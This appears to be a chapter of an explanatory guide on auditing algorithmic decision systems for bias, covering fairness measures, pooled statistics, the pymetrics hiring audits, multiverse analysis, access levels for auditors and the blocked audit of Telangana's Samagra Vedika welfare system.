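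Other people prioritise equal error rates. A reliable borrower cares about her chance of being wrongly refused, and she can reasonably object if it is four times higher because of her group. To equalise that chance, the bank would normally need a different cut-off for each group, so it would refuse one applicant and accept another with the same risk. This may be illegal if the groups are defined by a protected attribute, such as race or sex.

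A third view is that selection rates should be equal, especially when people distrust the recorded outcomes. If some of the bank's branches record late payments more strictly than others, this will distort the base rate, the precision and both error rates. It won't affect selection rates, which are calculated without the outcomes. But equal selection rates don't account for real differences in risk, and a bank could achieve them by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

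How a system is used is a better guide to choosing a measure than any general ranking. When a system punishes people or takes something away, wrongful flags do the most harm, so the false positive rate deserves the most weight. When a system offers help, as Robot Laura does, the greater danger is missing someone who needs it. An auditor can ask the owners to choose a measure and explain their choice before they see any results. The auditor can then report the other measures too, so that readers can see the drawbacks of that choice and whom they affect.

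### How pooling hides bias

An auditor also has to choose which decisions to count together. Suppose an employer uses the same software for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (against group B) |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (against group A) |
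| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule by a statistically significant margin, but the rates are equal when the jobs are pooled. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Such a system could select men and women at equal rates overall and still be unfair.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose an employer accepts 80 percent of applicants from each group for job 1 and 20 percent for job 2. If 160 members of group A apply for job 1 and 40 for job 2, the employer selects 136 of them, or 68 percent. If 40 members of group B apply for job 1 and 160 for job 2, it selects 64, or 32 percent. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although both groups have the same selection rate within each job. The auditor may still want to know why group B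 applies mostly for the more selective job, but will not find the reason in the software's scores.

### Two studies of pymetrics

The case of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers, shows how much these choices matter. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as how willing they were to take risks and how quickly they processed information. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's successful employees, usually 50 to 100 people, from a sample of other players. The model then recommended applicants who played like those employees.

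The company tried to remove bias from each model before deploying it. It tested the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 previous players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. It then searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias. It deployed only models with an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a second-party audit of this process. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. To protect their independence, the university's auditors collected the money before delivering their findings, kept their tests secret from the company and had the final say over what they published. They also posted the contract and budget online.

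The auditors had access that outsiders rarely get. They read the source code for seven completed models but had the data for only one. They found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They then tried to make the system produce a biased model by manipulating the data on employees, and failed. However, the software did not stop a data scientist from deploying a model without testing it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

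The auditors also examined how pymetrics handled missing game data. If a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the overall median could misrepresent some groups. But when they tried other ways of filling the gaps, the model they tested still passed the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs the company used.

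Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, but the audit's scope was narrow. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They did not test whether the games predicted success at work. They also did not audit the company's annual checks on how its deployed models treated real applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained data on those applicants. The dataset covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block publication.

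When the researchers pooled all the applications, they found that the models had recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore about 0.90, well above the threshold. This agreed with an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers, who had also pooled the results.

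The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, because chance occasionally creates a large gap where there is no real difference. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results by *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work, and compares the *k*th smallest of *m* *p*-values with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. With 772 tests, for example, the limit for the tenth smallest is about 0.00065. The method counts every result up to the last one that meets its limit as significant, and keeps the expected share of false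 alarms among them to 5 percent or less.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The corrected figures are better for judging the vendor as a whole. The correction nearly eliminates the apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants but leaves a substantial amount against Black and Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant when a regulator investigates a single employer, because the regulator might examine only that employer's positions.

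After the correction, 25.9 percent of applications from Black applicants were for positions with adverse impact against Black people, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied for at least one such position. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly presents the 25.9 percent figure as a share of applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

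The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Wilson and colleagues checked whether the company's test worked as its documents described. That test used past players, who may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. The auditors recognised this risk and noted that the company's later checks on real applicants should catch it, but those checks were outside the audit's scope. The second study measured the results for real applicants and found that many positions fell short. The researchers could not establish why because they did not have the company's records of how it developed each model.

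The second study had no data on how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so it could not calculate error rates or establish whether the recommendations were right. It also had no data on how each employer used the recommendations. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation under US law, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The results are still a strong reason to test each position separately. The official example for New York City's audit law appears to pool data from several employers, which could have hidden everything the study found.

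Comparisons between groups also cannot detect when the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. The company stored each person's game results and reused them for other applications within 330 days, so someone whose style of play suited few models could be rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation.

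### Small groups and combined attributes

A minimum of 30 applicants excludes the least reliable comparisons, but it is still low. With 30 people in each group and selection rates of 60 and 40 percent, *z* is only 1.5. The impact ratio is 0.67, but the plausible range for the difference runs from 45 percentage points in favour of group A to about 5 in favour of group B. A gap of this size needs about 50 people in each group to reach significance. Even then, if the true rates were 60 and 40 percent, an auditor would miss the difference about half the time. With about 100 in each group, the auditor would find it about four times out of five.

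"No significant difference" can mean that the groups fared alike or that the auditor had too little data. Readers can tell which if the auditor reports the plausible range alongside the ratio. With very few people, an auditor can use an exact test, which calculates the probability of the observed result directly instead of using an approximation meant for large samples.

The auditor can also combine several small jobs by comparing the groups within each job and then averaging the differences. This avoids the false disparity that arises when groups apply for different jobs. However, opposite biases can still cancel out, since a 20-point gap against one group in one job would offset a 20-point gap against the other group in another. The auditor should check the direction of the gap in each job before averaging.

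Groups become smaller still when the auditor combines attributes, but some bias shows up only in the combinations. A system might recommend 60 percent of White men and Black women but only 40 percent of White women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate for each race and each sex is 50 percent.

Bommasani and colleagues examined disparities by race and sex together in the pymetrics data. The disparities were broadly similar to those for race alone, for both men and women. But 43.8 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 25.9 percent for Black applicants as a whole.

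That increase looks worse than it is. The models recommended 53.0 percent of Black women and 52.5 percent of all Black applicants, yet Black women had a lower average impact ratio, 0.80 compared with 0.84. This is probably because the auditor compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate. Splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise that highest rate, partly through chance, which lowers the ratio for the other groups. White men had a lower ratio than White applicants as a whole for the same reason. An auditor can avoid much of this effect by choosing one large comparison group in advance and using it throughout.

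Wilson and colleagues left combined groups out of their audit because US regulators did not require companies to test them. The company wanted to explore the issue, but according to the paper, it might have faced a legal challenge if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

An auditor cannot calculate a group's selection rate without knowing who belongs to the group. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 59.8 percent of applicants. The company had told its auditors that more than 75 percent of players completed its survey on race and sex. Both figures may be right, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask these questions.

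Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing information. They expect their results to understate adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race and had to leave out positions where too few applicants had stated it. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but missing data can distort an impact ratio in either direction.

Suppose 200 Black applicants apply for a job and the software recommends 100 of them, or 50 percent. Only half state their race. If the software recommends 40 of those who answer and 60 of those who don't, the auditor records a selection rate of 40 percent. If the rate for White applicants is 55 percent, the measured impact ratio is 0.73, but the true ratio is 0.91. If the 40 and 60 were reversed, the missing data would hide a disparity.

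The timing of the question affects this risk, because people who have just been rejected may be less willing to answer. The company asked straight after the games, when applicants presumably did not know the result. An auditor can also compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who did not. A large difference would suggest that those who answered are not typical of all applicants.

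Pymetrics investigated the problem using data from four clients that had collected the same information themselves. The study covered about 40,000 people, about 5,600 of whom appeared in both sets of records. People were more willing to give the information to pymetrics than to the employer, and this pattern was similar across groups. Wilson and colleagues found the result reassuring but not conclusive. It shows little about people who refused to answer either organisation.

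When records contain no information on race, auditors sometimes estimate it from names or neighbourhoods, as in the study of US tax audits. Mistakes in the estimates usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates of two equally large groups are 60 and 40 percent, and the estimates put 30 percent of each group in the other group. If these mistakes are unrelated to who was selected, the measured rates will be 54 and 46 percent. The impact ratio then rises from 0.67 to 0.85, so a system that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. If the mistakes are related to selection, for example because people in poorer neighbourhoods have lower selection rates whatever their race, the measured gap can also be too large. Auditors should therefore check the estimates against a sample of people who have stated their own race.

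Organisations often leave protected attributes out of their records to avoid discriminating, but this also makes discrimination harder to find. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that leaving indigenous status out of the Latin American child-welfare model only meant that nobody could monitor the disparity using the model's own variables. They recommended recording indigenous and migrant status solely for evaluation, where the model cannot use it.

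US employers may soon have less of this information. According to Constangy's *The Big Ten*, the EEOC has also proposed ending the record-keeping requirements connected with the Uniform Guidelines. Employers could still choose to keep the records, but those worried about being sued might prefer not to have them.

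## How is a disparity traced back to a design decision?

A gap in the bank's approval rates between two groups can come from chance, a real difference in repayment, skewed records or a design decision, such as the choice of a feature or a cut-off. Several of these can contribute at once, so an auditor who suspects a design decision has to estimate how much of the gap it explains.

An auditor can use a significance test to check whether a disparity could be due to chance. To check whether it reflects a real difference between the groups, she needs outcomes that don't depend on the model, such as repayments from a random sample of applicants whom the bank accepted regardless of score. To check whether it comes from skewed records, she can retrain the model on a more representative sample and see whether the disparity shrinks.

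### Changing one decision at a time

An auditor can test a design decision directly by changing it, keeping everything else the same and measuring the gap again. The simplest version is a counterfactual test, in which she changes one detail of an application and submits it again, using only black-box access. With DUO's published scoring table, for example, anyone can change a student's type of education and work out the new score by hand. One such test can show that a detail affects the result, but to find how much of a gap it explains, the auditor has to change it in many real applications and recalculate each group's approval rate.

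An auditor with more access can test the effect of removing a feature. She can keep the trained model and give every applicant the same value for the feature, which shows how much the current model relies on it. She can also retrain the model without the feature to see what a different design would have done. Retraining often has a smaller effect, because the new model relies more on other features that carry similar information.

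Correlated features can hide the cause of a disparity when auditors remove them one at a time. Suppose a bank's model uses both postcode and distance to the nearest branch. Removing either one alone and retraining might reduce the gap from 20 points to 19, which would suggest that neither matters. Removing both might reduce it to 8. Auditors should therefore remove such features together as well as separately. They can also replace a feature with a better measure of the same thing, so that the bank keeps information it has good reason to use.

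An auditor can test the effect of a target variable by retraining the model on a different target and changing nothing else, as the researchers did with the hospital score. Comparisons that change several things are harder to interpret. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compares RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to predict reoffending, with models trained on newly labelled records of what people did after release. The new models reduced the false negative rate by more than 65 percent, but they were also different types of model, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement. The study also includes a comparison that is easier to interpret, between two types of model trained on the same labels. They performed about equally well, but one had smaller differences in error rates between groups.

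An auditor can test a new cut-off without retraining the model by applying it to the existing scores. Before testing a change that requires retraining, she should retrain the unchanged design several times, because training usually involves some randomness. If the gap varies between 18 and 22 points across those runs, a fall to 19 after the change could be due to randomness alone.

### Change records and interviews

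To find when a gap appeared, the auditor plots each group's approval rate by week and uses change records to mark the date of every new release, data source and cut-off. A jump just after one of these dates suggests a cause, although a recession or an advertising campaign may have started the same week. In interviews, she can learn why a change was made and whether there were others that nobody logged. She should interview people before showing them the chart, because it may influence what they remember.

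Some decisions appear in neither source because nobody realised they were making them. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a paper on computational social science, found that researchers quite often relied on their software's default settings for choices such as what to do when a model fails to reach an answer. Auditors can find such choices by checking which of the system's settings match the defaults of the software it runs on.

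To see how the methods can work together, suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the bank in one month, and it approves 700 from group A and 500 from group B. With groups this large, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap (*z* is about 9). According to the change log, the bank recently replaced the feature "months in work over the past three years" with "months in the current job". Just before the change, it approved 69 percent of group A and 64 percent of group B. Many people in group B do seasonal work, so they are rarely unemployed for long but often start new jobs.

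The timing is suggestive, but the bank also began advertising in new districts that month, which could have attracted riskier applicants. The auditor therefore retrains the model with the old feature and scores the same 2,000 people. This model approves 690 from group A and 630 from group B, so the gap falls from 20 points to 6. The advertising cannot explain the drop, because both models scored the same applicants. The change of feature recorded in the log therefore accounts for about 14 of the 20 points.

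The auditor still has to check whether the new feature predicts group B's risk accurately. The bank's older loans include 400 to members of group B whom the new model would have refused. Of these borrowers, 28 defaulted, or 7 percent, with a margin of error from about 4.5 to 9.5 percent. That whole range is below the bank's cut-off of 10 percent, so the new feature exaggerates their risk. In an interview, the head of data says that a payroll company supplies the new feature automatically, which saves staff from typing in the old one. The remaining 6 points of the disparity may reflect a real difference or some other decision.

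### Testing every combination of decisions

An auditor who changes one decision at a time can miss decisions that matter only in combination. In a multiverse analysis, researchers build a version of a system for every combination of plausible decisions and compare the results. Psychologists developed the method after many published findings failed to replicate. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to measure fairness. They used US census survey data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health coverage, and varied nine design decisions.

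| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Features to leave out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Race groups to leave out of the training data | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
| Scaling of numbers | Original values or a standard scale |
| Age | Exact, ten-year bands, or three or four equal-sized groups |
| Income | Exact, $10,000 bands, or three or four equal-sized groups |
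| Encoding of ordered categories | Separate yes/no columns or a single number |
| Type of model | Logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting or elastic net |
| Split between training and test records | Purely random, or balanced by coverage, by race or by both |
| Cut-off | A score of 0.5, or treating the lowest 10 or 25 percent of scores as "not covered" |

Multiplying the numbers of options (4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3) gives 61,440 versions. For each, the researchers calculated the true positive rate and false positive rate for nine race groups. They found the largest gap between any two groups for each rate and used the larger of the two as the fairness score. A score of 0 means both rates are equal across all groups, and 1 is the worst possible result.

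The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19), so versions with similar accuracy could differ greatly in fairness.

To estimate the influence of each decision, Simson and colleagues divided up the variance of the scores, a method called functional analysis of variance. For a single decision, the calculation is:

share of variation = variance of the average scores for each option / variance of all the scores

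For example, the type of model has a share near zero if the average score is about the same for every type. The method then calculates how much more each pair of decisions explains together than separately, and does the same for larger combinations. Nine decisions have 511 effects in total, including those of the single decisions.

Three of these effects explained 77 percent of the variation. How the records were split accounted for 37.5 percent, the cut-off for 8.1 percent, and the combination of the two for another 31.3 percent. No other effect reached 1 percent, including that of removing race or sex from the features. The combination mattered because the same cut-off could make models more or less fair depending on the split. Treating the lowest 10 percent of scores as "not covered" produced the least fair models when the split was balanced by coverage, but the fairest on average with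 any other split.

The split mattered most, which is surprising because it mainly determines which people the model is tested on. Very small groups may explain this. The smallest race group made up about 0.01 percent of the training data, so a test set of 30,000 people would include about three of its members. If the model is wrong about all three, the fairness score can jump to nearly 1, and a different split changes who is in the test set. The researchers repeated the analysis with five sets of random numbers and got very similar shares, but that would also happen if small groups made every split unreliable. The result may therefore reflect the fragility of the measure more than the models themselves. Simson and colleagues warn that the ranking may not apply to other systems.

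A random 1 percent of the versions, about 614 models, was enough to identify the most influential decisions, but not to rank the minor ones reliably.

### The same model with different fairness scores

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept the models the same and varied only how they evaluated them. They compared race groups separately or combined all minorities into one group, kept or dropped the groups missing from the training data, and tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. This gave 28 evaluations of each model. For 94.5 percent of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 in the original evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

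Combining groups can easily hide a problem. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70 percent of covered people in the majority, 72 percent in a minority of 900 and 40 percent in a minority of 100. The largest gap between groups is 32 points, but if the auditor combines the two minorities, their rate is 68.8 percent and the gap with the majority is only 1.2 points.

A company could run many evaluations and publish only the most flattering. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call this fairness hacking and describe two forms of it. One is to keep the same fairness measure but choose which attributes to report, and the other is to search for a measure that gives the desired answer. When they applied 12 measures to a model that predicted how much medical care people would use, four suggested bias against White people and eight suggested bias against Black people.

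Selective reporting can also make an unbiased algorithm look biased. Meding and Hagendorff simulated such an algorithm and 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes/no attributes, and some attributes appeared to show bias by chance. Even testing 20 unrelated attributes at the usual 5 percent significance threshold gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive.

Correcting for the number of tests prevents most false alarms, but a company could also use the correction to hide a real racial gap by testing race alongside many irrelevant attributes. In the medical data, the model's true positive rate differed between racial groups by 12.1 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for all 134 attributes, the range included zero and the gap no longer counted as significant.

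### Fixing the test plan in advance

An auditor can guard against all this by writing down the tests before anyone sees the results. The plan should name the records, the groups and their minimum sizes, the fairness measure, the threshold for concern and the correction for multiple tests. Meding and Hagendorff recommend registering such plans with a neutral party, as many researchers do with experiments. The auditor can still investigate something unexpected if she labels the extra tests as exploratory.

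An evaluation plan is less useful if the company has already run every evaluation privately and then plans the one whose results it likes best. Simson and colleagues favour publishing the results of all reasonable evaluations instead. The two safeguards work well together because readers can then see whether the planned test gave the system an unusually favourable result.

The plan should also specify the software and hardware. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran the same models on the same records at different levels of arithmetic precision. Small changes in rounding did not reverse any verdict in the tests they had planned. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. A compressed language model selected 54 percent of people instead of 45 percent, and it passed a sex-bias test that the original had failed, because the gap in selection rates between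 the sexes fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, below the limit of 5. When they made the compressed model select as many people as the original, it failed too. Every verdict that changed at the original cut-offs was within the margin of error, so auditors who report that margin are unlikely to be misled.

### Newer uses of multiverse analysis and its weaknesses

Since 2025, researchers have used multiverse analysis for more than measuring fairness. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which design choices were acceptable in a health-coverage model and used the answers to narrow down 16,352 possible versions. *Adapting Multiverse Analysis for Prediction* (2026) presents a dashboard that shows decision-makers which modelling choices change a person's predicted risk of reoffending.

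Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, built 900 versions of models that predict long-term unemployment from German administrative records. Each model gave a set of possible answers, designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. The researchers found that a model could meet that target overall but systematically miss it for a minority, and that design decisions affected how uncertain the predictions were for different groups. They built these models for research, but an auditor would need a company's data and code to do the same with its system.

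The usual way of estimating influence also has a technical flaw, which Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*. It relies on a second model that learns to predict the fairness score from the decisions, and that model may learn badly. In an example they constructed with three decisions, switching either of the first two always changed accuracy by 5 points, but whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the other, so the changes cancelled out on average. Switching the third always changed accuracy by 4 points. The method Simson and colleagues used in 2024 wrongly ranked the third decision as the most influential.

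Rewolinski and colleagues instead compare versions that differ in only one decision and measure the spread of their results directly. On real examples, the two methods mostly agreed. The new method can also rank decisions by the worst damage they could do. In another invented case, one of 12 decisions reduced accuracy by 30 points, but only in 32 of 4,096 versions. That decision ranked last by average influence and first by worst case. The worst-case ranking is more useful for an auditor worried about rare but serious harm.

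No calculation can settle which versions to include. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe two teams that analysed the same surveys of teenagers' technology use and well-being. One found only a small association. The other disagreed with some of the first team's choices, ran its own analysis and found a substantial association for girls who used social media. A company could similarly make its system look robust by including many harmless variations. Conversely, including options that no careful team would choose can exaggerate how much fairness varies. Simson and colleagues, for example, included dropping minorities from the data, which they consider highly questionable. Because the percentage of versions that show no bias depends on which ones are included, a figure of 90 percent does not mean the system has a 90 percent chance of being unbiased.

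### Auditing single hiring decisions

A multiverse analysis can help explain a gap between groups, but a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a counterfactual test for each decision. The auditor replaces the applicant's protected attributes with those of the favoured group, keeps her qualifications the same and scores her again. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for a person to review.

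Barach tested this on models he trained himself, not on a real hiring system. He used two public datasets, one on income and one on reoffending. In the income dataset, earning more than $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage of hiring. When the test gave applicants the attributes of the supposedly favoured group, 8 percent of the decisions in this dataset changed. Only 0.9 percent of applicants went from rejected to accepted, while 7.1 percent went from accepted to rejected. This suggests that at least one attribute did not work as the method assumes. Age is a likely candidate, because the method treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, although they often earn more than younger people.

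Barach's main result is an AUC of 0.963 for detecting biased decisions. He defined a biased decision as one that changes under the test, and measured how well the size of the change in score predicted this. The AUC therefore shows that large changes in score tend to change decisions, not that the method finds discrimination. He also reports that reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest changes would find 55 percent of the wrongly rejected applicants. But the test itself defines who was wrongly rejected, so it already identifies all of them, and their cases make up less than 1 percent of decisions.

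An earlier version of the method ranked decisions by how much of the score came from protected attributes. It did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.265, because it ignored the cut-off. An applicant far below the cut-off would fail even without the several points she lost because of her sex, but a single lost point can change the result for someone just below it.

Auditors also need to interpret the explanations with care. In Barach's worked example, changing an applicant's protected attributes raised her score from 28 to 66. The explanation attributed about 10 points of the increase to sex, 7 to age and 5 to race, which leaves more than 16 points unexplained. The explanation came from a simpler model that only approximates the one under audit.

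Correcting every flagged decision reduced the disparity in the income data but did not remove it. The impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45. It remained far below 0.8 because education and working hours also differed between the sexes. Barach also reports that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, and advises auditors to set a new one for each system. The advice is sensible, but he gives no figures for this finding.

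### Does changing a race field isolate the effect of race?

When an auditor changes only the race field, she learns whether the model uses that field. Barach acknowledges that this does not measure causes in the real world. Under a broader standard, which he attributes to Kusner and colleagues, the decision should be the same in a world where the applicant's race was different. In that world, the applicant might have gone to another school, lived in another district and had another career, so much of the application would change too. To test this, an auditor needs a causal model of how race affects each of those things, and people can reasonably disagree about that model.

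A more basic objection starts from the view that protected categories are social constructs, as Meding and Hagendorff describe them. If race consists partly of where people live and how others treat them, then changing one field produces a combination of facts that may hardly exist in real life, rather than the same applicant with a different race. Someone who takes this view can argue that the test measures the effect of a label and misses most of what race involves.

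The reply is that the label is often what matters. If two applications are identical except for race and the bank approves only one, it has treated race as a reason, however race is defined. This seems right, but it means the test is much better at finding bias than at ruling it out, because a model with no race field will always pass, even if it uses postcode to much the same effect.

An employer or a model may associate a name with social class, religion or age as well as race, so a difference in scores could reflect any of these. An auditor who uses many names for each group, and matches them for class as closely as possible, can be more confident that race explains the result, but not certain.

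### Systems that nobody can rebuild

Retraining requires the original data, code and settings. A supplier may refuse to share them, the organisation may have deleted old records to comply with privacy law, or the model may cost too much to train again. Human choices are even harder to rerun. At DUO, nobody could reproduce how staff had chosen which students to visit, so auditors could compare the results of each stage but could not test how different instructions would have changed them.

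An auditor in this position can still submit test cases and compare results before and after logged changes. She can also train a substitute model to imitate the system's scores, then experiment on the substitute. But two models can give nearly the same scores while relying on different correlated features, so what she learns about the substitute may not be true of the original. She should check any suspected cause with test cases on the real system. If she cannot, she should report the disparity without claiming to know which decision produced it.

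## How much of a complex system can an auditor see and understand?

An auditor who cannot rebuild a system may still be able to inspect it. But the owner may refuse to show her the code, data or documents, or she may have them all and still be unable to follow how the system reaches its results. People use "black box" for both problems, although either can occur without the other. DUO's risk profile was simple enough to calculate by hand, but nobody could check a score without the scoring table. The internal numbers of an open-weight language model are free to download, but there are billions of them, and no one can work out what the model will do by reading them.

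A contract or a court order can overcome a refusal. Neither makes a complex model easier to understand.

### What each level of access can show

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur point out that black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs, protects a company's trade secrets, works for any type of model and costs little to repeat. They also argue that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters might decide differently if they knew an auditor was watching.

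That guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the same version that the public uses. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed cars to cut their emissions during official tests. An AI company could similarly send an auditor's queries to a more carefully tuned model.

Black-box tests can also miss rare rules. Suppose the bank's code contains a forgotten rule that refuses everyone who works for one employer, and 1 in 10,000 applicants works there. An auditor who submits 3,000 random applications has a 74 percent chance of never triggering the rule. Somebody reading the code could find it much more easily.

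| Access | Questions an auditor can answer | Questions that may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does changing a name change the score? Do identical applications get the same result? | How often is the system wrong about real people? Why does a gap exist? |
| Data and documents | What are the error rates for each group? Whom do the records leave out? What did the designers intend and test? | Does the running system match its documents? |
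| Code and model internals | Which features does the model use? Does the code contain hidden rules? | Did the owners have good reasons for their choices? What do staff do with the scores? |

An auditor with more technical access does not necessarily know more about the results. For example, if she has the code but no record of what happened to applicants, she cannot calculate an error rate.

Researchers also name these levels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "white-box" for access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code and documents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as white-box. An audit report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditor received.

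According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have full access, regulators and trusted outside auditors have at least partial access, and independent researchers have only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access beyond black-box as highly limited for the most advanced models. Developers also often decline to promise that they won't train on an auditor's test questions, and such training could contaminate later audits.

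*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists logs, documentation and development records alongside test results as evidence that an auditor can weigh against a specific claim. A document is good evidence of what its writers knew or intended when they wrote it, but weaker evidence of what the system does. Suppose the bank's manual gives the cut-off as 0.10, but the log shows that the system refused applicants who scored 0.09. Either someone changed the cut-off without updating the manual, or another rule is causing the refusals. Either way, the auditor has a finding. She should also check that the manual describes the version now in use.

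### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies often cite trade secrecy when they refuse access, and some laws support them. Cen and Alur point out that the risk-assessment provisions of California's consumer privacy law do not require a business to "divulge trade secrets". Even regulators enforcing the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, must limit their measures to what is necessary and proportionate. An auditor therefore has a stronger case if she explains which question each file would help her answer.

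However, trade-secret law mainly protects companies against people who take or leak their secrets. It does not generally stop a company from showing its code to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, so refusing is usually the company's choice. Before signing, the auditor should agree with the company on what she may publish.

Personal data raise a different problem, because the people in the records have rights that the company cannot waive for them. An auditor can reduce the risk to their privacy by requesting only the fields she needs, with names removed, or by working on the company's computers. She can also write the test, have the company run it and receive only the totals. This last option reveals the least about individuals, but she has to trust that the company used the complete records.

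### The blocked audit of Samagra Vedika

Officials in the Indian state of Telangana use a system called Samagra Vedika to help decide who qualifies for welfare. The state began introducing it in 2016, according to the Pulitzer Center. Before that, officials checked applications through home visits and paper documents.

The system combines records from several government databases, where the same person's name or address may be spelled differently. Software from the private company Posidex Technologies estimates which records belong to the same person, a task called entity resolution. Someone has to choose how similar two records must be to count as a match. If the cut-off is too loose, the system may list one person's car in another person's file, and a poor family may appear too wealthy for benefits. If it is too strict, the system will miss people who have claimed twice.

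In January 2024, Al Jazeera reported that people had lost benefits because of wrongly matched records. Amnesty International (2024) had spent the previous year trying to audit the system. Ideally, its researchers wanted the data, documentation and code. India's right-to-information law exempts trade secrets unless there is a larger public interest in disclosing them. The authority responded to a request for the code and data by saying that the company had rights over them, without considering the public interest.

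The researchers then planned a black-box test of EntityMatch, the general-purpose product on which Samagra Vedika is based. They would submit invented records, some with true duplicates, and measure whether the software was consistent, accurate and fair to different groups. For example, they might invent 1,000 families, 200 of whom had applied twice. If the software flagged 190 of these and 40 of the other 800, it would detect 95 percent of duplicates and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest families. Repeating the test with names from different communities could show whether the software made more errors for some communities than others.

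The researchers never ran the test because access to the product cost too much. Amnesty International acknowledged that the results might not have applied to Samagra Vedika anyway. The state could have used a different cut-off, and its real records may contain mistakes that the invented ones lacked.

Investigators learned more from documents. Journalists and independent researchers used information requests to find out how the state structured its data. Amnesty International also studied a presentation that state officials had given to the World Bank. The officials began with the money the system would save and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. This suggests that they worried more about losing money than about falsely accusing people, although the order of topics in a sales pitch is weak evidence.

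Outsiders without access to the system cannot settle how many people it wrongly excludes. A defender of the system told South First, in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, that its efficiency had improved from 84 percent and that Al Jazeera had highlighted a single wrongful exclusion. Amnesty International, drawing on Al Jazeera's reporting, wrote that systems of this kind may have excluded tens of thousands to millions of people. An efficiency rate could settle this only if it showed how many eligible families lost their benefits.

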